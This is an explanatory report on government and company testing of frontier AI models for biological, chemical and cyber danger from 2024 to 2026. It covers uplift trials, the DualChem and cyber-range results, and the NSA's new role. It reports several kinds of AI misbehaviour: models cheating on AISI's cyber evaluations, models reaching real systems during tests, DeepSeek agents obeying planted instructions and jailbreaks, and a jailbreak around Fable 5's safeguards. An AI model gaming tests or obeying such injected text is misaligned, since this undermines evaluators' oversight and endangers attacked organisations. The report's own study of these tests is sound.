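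People with access to the models did better on most other measures. They grew their cells about six days sooner and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

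The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials on hand, and the researchers had simplified some tasks and split the work into separate pieces. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. No comparable public trial has tested experienced biologists in the laboratory or used the models of late 2026.

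### How high scores and a null result fit together

An exam compares a model with an expert, whereas the trial compared novices with and without a model. A model can outscore a virologist and still be of little use to someone who cannot describe the problem or recognise a wrong answer. When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

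Some of the necessary skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. Between weeks two and eight, the people with models became less confident that AI was helping them, while those without became more confident that it would have helped.

A long procedure can also make real uplift harder to detect. Suppose a project has three independent steps, which novices complete 55%, 25% and 50% of the time. About 7% of people would finish. If a model raised the first rate from 55% to 69%, as in the cell task, the share who finish would rise only to about 9%. In groups the size of Hong's, about five people would finish without the model and seven with it, a difference the trial could not reliably detect.

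The laboratory result is consistent with the British finding on protocols, since a model may greatly improve a novice's written plan without much improving the novice's ability to carry it out. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it did not publish a comparison with people who had no model, and keen participants might both use the model more and work harder. In Hong's trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

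### What government specialists can add

Little is publicly known about what government scientists do in these tests. UK AISI works with Dstl on dual-use science, but neither has described Dstl's role in testing any particular model. In the United States, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with o1's biology tests, and the Energy and Homeland Security departments were to plan classified tests. None of these bodies appears to have published the result of a classified test.

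Secret records of past weapons programmes could show testers which routes skilled teams took and where they got stuck. A model that can solve a problem that held up a state programme for years is more worrying than one that can explain a textbook technique well. Some of this history is public. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, whereas the nerve agent it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Governments presumably know much more about their own former programmes and those of other countries.

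Hong's trial shows why evidence about real failures is valuable. The researchers consulted experts and ran pilots but misjudged the difficulty of the tasks. Novices did much better than expected at growing cells and much worse at assembling DNA and producing a virus. However, records from old weapons programmes might not have produced a better forecast for students in 2025, because those programmes employed professionals who used the equipment of their day.

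Intelligence about hostile groups would also help testers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a test should specify who the attacker is, what that attacker already has and which obstacle the model removes. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know what a particular group wants and which skills it lacks. Without that knowledge, testers have to imagine a user, and their choice affects the result, because basic instructions might help a student a lot but a trained chemist not at all.

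The obstacles also differ between chemical and biological weapons. *It's time we took Chem out of Chem-Bio* points out that a pathogen can spread from person to person, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone makes and releases. A chemical attacker may therefore have more trouble with materials and production than with the chemistry, and a written chemistry test would miss most of those difficulties.

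Nearly everything else comes from open science, including the techniques, the people who can write and mark questions, and the methods for running a trial. None of the results above seems to have required classified information. Hong and colleagues' advisory board did include national security experts, along with virologists and biosecurity specialists. It advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and approved publication.

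### DualChem

DualChem, which Scale released on 28 October 2026, is the clearest public example of American government specialists shaping a chemical test. Scale developed it under a research agreement signed with the US testing centre in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government picked chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to start with. Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026) says government experts then helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories.

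The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and purification. Chemists wrote the questions so that each could come from a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Scale has kept them private. It tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%, with the best at about 67%.

Scale also measured uplift on the questions. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. With help, they did about as well as the average model did alone, so they may have added little to its answers. The gain is sizeable, but it was in written answers by people who already had some training, and it does not show how many of them could have done the work in a laboratory.

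DualChem also tests how models respond to risk. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, but still answered it in most cases. Their ratings of the risk's severity agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

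The questions almost certainly contain no classified information, since a private company put them to dozens of commercial models. The government's knowledge informed the choice of subjects. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government was responsible for analysing the results and making policy. No one has promised to act if a model reaches a particular score on the benchmark.

### Company thresholds for weapons

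Developers set such thresholds themselves. Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of its older threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". Hong's trial, which included Opus 4, found modest uplift. This does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial tested only novices and its results came nine months after the decision.

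Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. Three weeks later Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way, because that model shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

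People could reasonably disagree about whether a 1.4-fold gain for novices counts as "meaningful" help from a model, so even a precise laboratory result could not settle the question. Anthropic therefore combines several kinds of evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests.

*Section 2*, an outside summary of that evidence, gives some of the figures. In a trial on writing virology protocols, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The new model was clearly more helpful, but the average plan still had several serious errors. In another test, the model predicted what genetic sequences do. On average it did better than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists but did not consistently match the top tenth. For chemistry, Anthropic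 relied on red-teaming by two experts in defence against chemical weapons, a small number for such a broad subject.

It has become harder to judge whether a model meets the higher threshold. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August 2026, Anthropic had also updated the threshold for new weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so it may have judged models by different standards at different times.

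Critics say opinion has replaced measurement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, describes the tests for the higher threshold as having drifted towards "vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones. The *Review of the CB risk determination* likewise finds that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on failures people noticed in red-teaming, such as poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated advice. Human judgement is a reasonable fallback when automated tests are too easy, but outsiders cannot repeat it, and it depends heavily on who the experts are. This strengthens the case for including people who know how real weapons programmes worked.

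Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

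Government results play a much smaller visible part in these decisions than in Anthropic's nuclear assessments, which relied entirely on the NNSA. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. It says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its decisions on risk and release, but the final judgement is its own. UK AISI assesses models against companies' thresholds, so its findings may have influenced earlier decisions. But *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the institute did not get to test before release. Anthropic therefore had no British test results for the model when it decided that it fell short of CB-2.

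## Cyber tests and the arrival of Claude Mythos, 2024 to 2026

Hacking is the easiest to score of all the dangerous abilities that governments test. A tester can hide a code inside a practice system and check whether the model returns it, whereas a biologist has to judge whether a model's laboratory plan would work. This is one reason UK AISI and CAISI have published detailed cyber scores for named models. The scores rose steadily until early 2026, then jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

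### How a machine marks a hacking test

The standard short exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers set up a small system with a weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model works with ordinary software tools until it submits the flag or runs out of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A program checks the submitted string, so testers can repeat a challenge many times, and on every new model, without paying an expert to mark it.

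By July 2026, UK AISI had 96 short tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines apprentice tasks as needing roughly one to three years in cyber security, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. Tasks at an easier level need a technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little knowledge of security.

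Each of these tasks tests a particular skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. To test whether a model can do that, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network with security weaknesses. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which the institute thinks would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Testers also count the steps each model completes, so they can compare models that never finish.

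Small gains in reliability matter a lot over a long sequence. If a model had the same independent chance *p* of completing each step of a 32-step attack, its chance of finishing would be *p*<sup>32</sup>. A model with a 96.3% success rate per step would finish about 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% rate would finish about 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but this compounding partly explains why completed attacks can rise suddenly.

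Automatic marking can confirm that a model obtained the correct flag, but not that it used the skill the testers wanted to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some benchmark designers add checks against this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a benchmark called CyberGym, in which the model must crash a program through a particular known flaw. The crash counts only if repairing that flaw prevents it.

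### Human time as a yardstick

As models pass more of the short tasks, evaluators also estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

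If the horizon starts at *H*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

*H*(*t*) = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time, *d*, at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. With any single model left out, the second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

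These figures rest on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. UK AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the institute had few human timings for those. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old and new ones fairly. It allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and the best models were still improving at that limit, so the published time horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

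Success rates on tasks of fixed difficulty also rose. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits to find and repair flaws in their own software. It did not put the model on general sale.

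UK AISI's tests confirmed much of the improvement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

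The institute's first published results came from an early version of the model. A newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Glasswing participants received, so the first results probably understated what their model could do. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model that succeeds in three could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

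OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos within weeks. It finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Today reported that it scored 71.4% on the hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. The Mythos figure differs from the 73% published earlier in April, perhaps because the institute had changed the tasks or tested another version of the model. The two models' scores are too close to rank them with confidence. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a task that could take an expert about 12 hours.

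The short tasks were now too easy to measure further progress. Even with the limit on tokens, the newer Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time. UK AISI said it was unclear whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### How much of the jump was real

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit it.

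It combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploiting flaws into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal because they used the early version of Mythos Preview or tests that both models nearly passed in full. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but its jump above the trend is well supported.

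The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no public benchmark of that ability was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

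Organisations that used the model reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. But in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Since those tools had already searched the code, there may have been little left to find.

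Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws probably came more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The abilities to find and exploit flaws also help each other. A model that exploits a suspected flaw proves that it is real, so people do not have to check it.

### Why officials took it seriously

Officials had evidence beyond Anthropic's own account. The company had given up sales by restricting the model, which made its warning more credible, and a government institute had then seen the model take over a simulated network. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy institute IAPS urged governments to treat Mythos and the wider trend as a national security risk requiring urgent action. UK AISI later wrote that the jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings.

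The most prominent statement came in June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance expected AI to transform both attack and defence and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That summer the American government went further and gave the NSA a classified benchmark for cyber ability under Executive Order 14409.

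In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates but that observers had not yet seen a comparable increase in attacks. Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using well-known weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The officials were right to expect trouble within months, but the attacks the NCSC described did not depend on the rare skills that had made Mythos famous.

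### Newer models and a harder range

By late July 2026, four publicly available commercial models had finished The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also compared models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

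GPT-6 Astra brought another large improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved 34.

UK AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of its 12 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

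| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
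| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs but may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is nevertheless far too large to be luck. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

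In July UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 8 December it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had released in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Neither finished AISI's hardest range, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This gives defenders roughly five months between an ability's first appearance in a commercial model and its arrival in one that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A company that restricts its best model may therefore gain defenders only a little time.

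### What the ranges leave out

No security team watches the network in these tests. A model is not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a company's staff might respond by disconnecting the machine it is using. The tests therefore reward speed and persistence but not stealth. In The Last Ones, the attacker also starts inside the network and has a planted route to follow. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy answered part of that question by adding stronger controls, but it did not test the model against human defenders.

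The institute also tested reduced-safeguard versions of the American models, so an ordinary customer could not necessarily get the same results.

Testers exclude real targets for legal and safety reasons, but models have sometimes reached them by accident. UK AISI's August incident was one of several in 2026. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic means such as exposed login details, which suggests that some real organisations are easier to enter than a purpose-built range.

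These gaps matter when a company has to apply a threshold. OpenAI places a model in its highest cyber category, Critical, if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, or can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The Zero Energy result makes Astra look closer to meeting the first condition, but it is debatable whether a network without defenders counts as a hardened target. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

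### CAISI's open assessments of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek are good examples of what a government can publish about a model's cyber ability. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says CAISI built some of the benchmarks privately with universities and other federal agencies, but does not name the agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

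CAISI also tested how well the models resisted hijacking and jailbreaks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

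The second evaluation, published in May 2026, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and explains its methods more fully. For the cyber part, CAISI used 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform developed by Arizona State University:

| Model | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimated) |

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated its overall score with item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology tests. In CAISI's version, model *i* has an ability *θ*<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has a difficulty *δ*<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is:

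*p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *δ*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability into points, and a 200-point gain roughly triples the odds of success, which would raise a 50% chance to about 75%. Across cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind the leading models covers all these areas together, rather than hacking alone.

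DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions matter because the evaluations carried an obvious political message. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had responded to the first one by declaring that "American AI dominates".

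Other testers can check open results of this kind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI reached the same conclusion from its own short tasks, but on its cyber ranges GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5.

### What the NCSC and the NSA can add

Public benchmarks often use software flaws that have already been reported and fixed, so a high score can partly reflect memory. An intelligence agency may know of unpublished flaws, and a model that found one could not have been remembering a public answer. The agency would have to run the test on its own computers to protect the secret. It might also prefer to keep the flaw for spying or have the software's maker fix it at once. Neither the NCSC nor the NSA is publicly known to have tested a model this way.

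Knowledge of real attackers helps testers decide what to measure. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, efficiency and scale. The agency also reports that attackers use old weaknesses. Both findings are reasons to measure how easily a model can attack many neglected systems, as well as whether it can defeat one strong network. As with weapons tests, an agency that watches foreign states can also tell testers which steps those states already manage without AI.

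A benchmark usually gives every challenge the same weight, but a flaw in a power company's controls matters much more than one in a little-used program. The NCSC advises the organisations that run essential services and has a better view of which failures would spread. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC helped design UK AISI's harder ranges, which is a rare public sign of such knowledge influencing what a test contains, although the institute has not explained what the NCSC changed.

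The NSA's contribution is harder to trace. The agency presumably knows a good deal about how hostile states break into networks, but the clearest public example of its experts helping with a test before June 2026 is their commentary on o1's attempts at public hacking challenges in 2024.

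## The National Security Agency takes the leading role, June to December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, making the NSA responsible for deciding which AI models are dangerous as hacking tools. Until then the agency had mostly helped with other people's tests. Its experts commented on o1's attempts at hacking challenges in 2024, and by May 2026 it was testing Claude Mythos Preview for itself, according to Defense One (2026).

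Officials had spent the spring debating whether the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, or the intelligence agencies should oversee evaluations. Jim Himes, a Democratic member of Congress, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. He was arguing for equipping the NSA as much as for testing models, and the agency has since pursued both aims.

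Trump rejected an earlier draft of the order that month, hours before he was due to sign it, because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft gave the government 90 days to examine a new model before release, and the June order cut this to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had reportedly led the opposition to the longer period. He called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

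### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, which covers testing, gave the treasury secretary, the NSA director and the CISA director 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They had to consult several White House officials and, through the head of NIST, the Commerce Department. CAISI does not appear in the text.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no score or list of abilities from which a developer could work out where the threshold lies. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its own model performed.

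The clause then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult CISA and the White House. The wording is ambiguous. Grammatically, "such a determination" seems to refer to the choice of threshold, but Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take it to mean that the three agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models pass it. The NSA has a large say under either reading, but under the second it has to agree on the threshold with two other agencies.

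Clause (b) sets out a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The terms have to protect the company's secrets and can limit what the government does with the model.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

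Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Press reports often describe them as ending with public release, but the public might wait longer. The partners are meant to use their early access to find and fix weaknesses in essential services. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need covered models for their defence. Anthropic had already tried this kind of staged release with Project Glasswing. The order gives the government a role in choosing who gets early access but lists no criteria.

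Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to take two models off the market.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the system was less voluntary than it looked. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." He is right that a company has no way to contest the NSA's decision, since section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court. But the NSA cannot easily run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's help. A company that refused would probably receive the label only after release, when the 30-day preview no longer mattered. The order attaches no legal duty to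 the label, so its effect depends on how other officials use it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways a voluntary system could miss risks: major developers could decline to take part, the NSA could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. Agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets.

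Of the three lead agencies, the NSA was in the best position to do the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI. The NSA had escaped the worst cuts, although the administration had purged its leadership the year before.

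### What happened to nuclear and biological tests

Only hacking ability can make a model "covered". A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would not qualify if it was mediocre at cyber attacks. This may not matter much for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to be strong in both subjects, but a specialised biology model could be dangerous without being able to hack anything.

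Three days after signing the order, Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had assigned nuclear tests to the Energy Department and asked for a plan for classified chemical and biological ones. Nuclear, chemical and biological testing thus lost the legal basis the memorandum had provided, and only cyber testing had a new one. The other tests could continue, however. CAISI still had its agreements with developers and its 2025 instructions to lead unclassified evaluations of biological and chemical risks, and the NNSA could keep testing models under its general authority over nuclear security.

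It is not publicly known who now runs classified nuclear, chemical or biological tests of new models, or whether anyone does. The classified annex to the June memorandum, due in early September, may have settled this. Other agencies might use the 30-day window, since the order offers access to "the Federal Government", not just the NSA. But they could test a model that way only if its hacking score qualified it for the window and the terms of access allowed tests on subjects other than hacking.

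Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, wants the definition of a covered model to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities and the ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, he argues, the government could miss a danger until it materialises. His colleague Joe O'Brien adds that the benchmark should cover models that companies build only for their own use, because they deploy their most capable models internally first and may never release them.

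Sacks defended the narrow scope. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government would review only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version. This keeps the burden on companies small, and it made sense to begin with hacking, because Mythos had just shown a sudden jump there and testers can score the results automatically. But this does not explain why the administration didn't tell the public who handles risks other than hacking.

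### CAISI's reports and Senator Budd's letter

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid worries that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons, so the pause apparently also applied to reports on biological weapons, which the new benchmark does not cover.

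Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and helping other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and asked for the NSA and CAISI to work together.

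The case against publication is that a detailed report on what a model can attack, and how, could help an attacker. This is a good reason to withhold test tasks, working exploits and the prompts that drew out a model's best performance, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. In May, CAISI had published the share of hacking challenges that GPT-5.5 solved, and a criminal could do little with that number. A hostile state might learn from such scores which company's model was most worth stealing, but companies advertise their models' abilities anyway.

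The pause was incomplete or had ended by July, when CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is an open Chinese model, and Budd's request matters most for American models that CAISI sees before release.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ordering the company to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier. He also ordered it to stop any foreign national from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

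Fable 5 was the version for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to find software flaws to attack. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had found a way around those safeguards. Officials feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would use the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen turned up only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new frontier models.

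Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because neither side has published the jailbreak. Testers could settle the dispute by running the jailbroken Fable 5 and a few rival models on the same software and comparing what they found. But the classified benchmark did not exist yet, and the Commerce Department seems to have acted on a tip from another company, according to the Brennan Center. Under the executive order, the department had only a consultative role in designing the tests.

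The ban also affected the government's own testers, as parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October.

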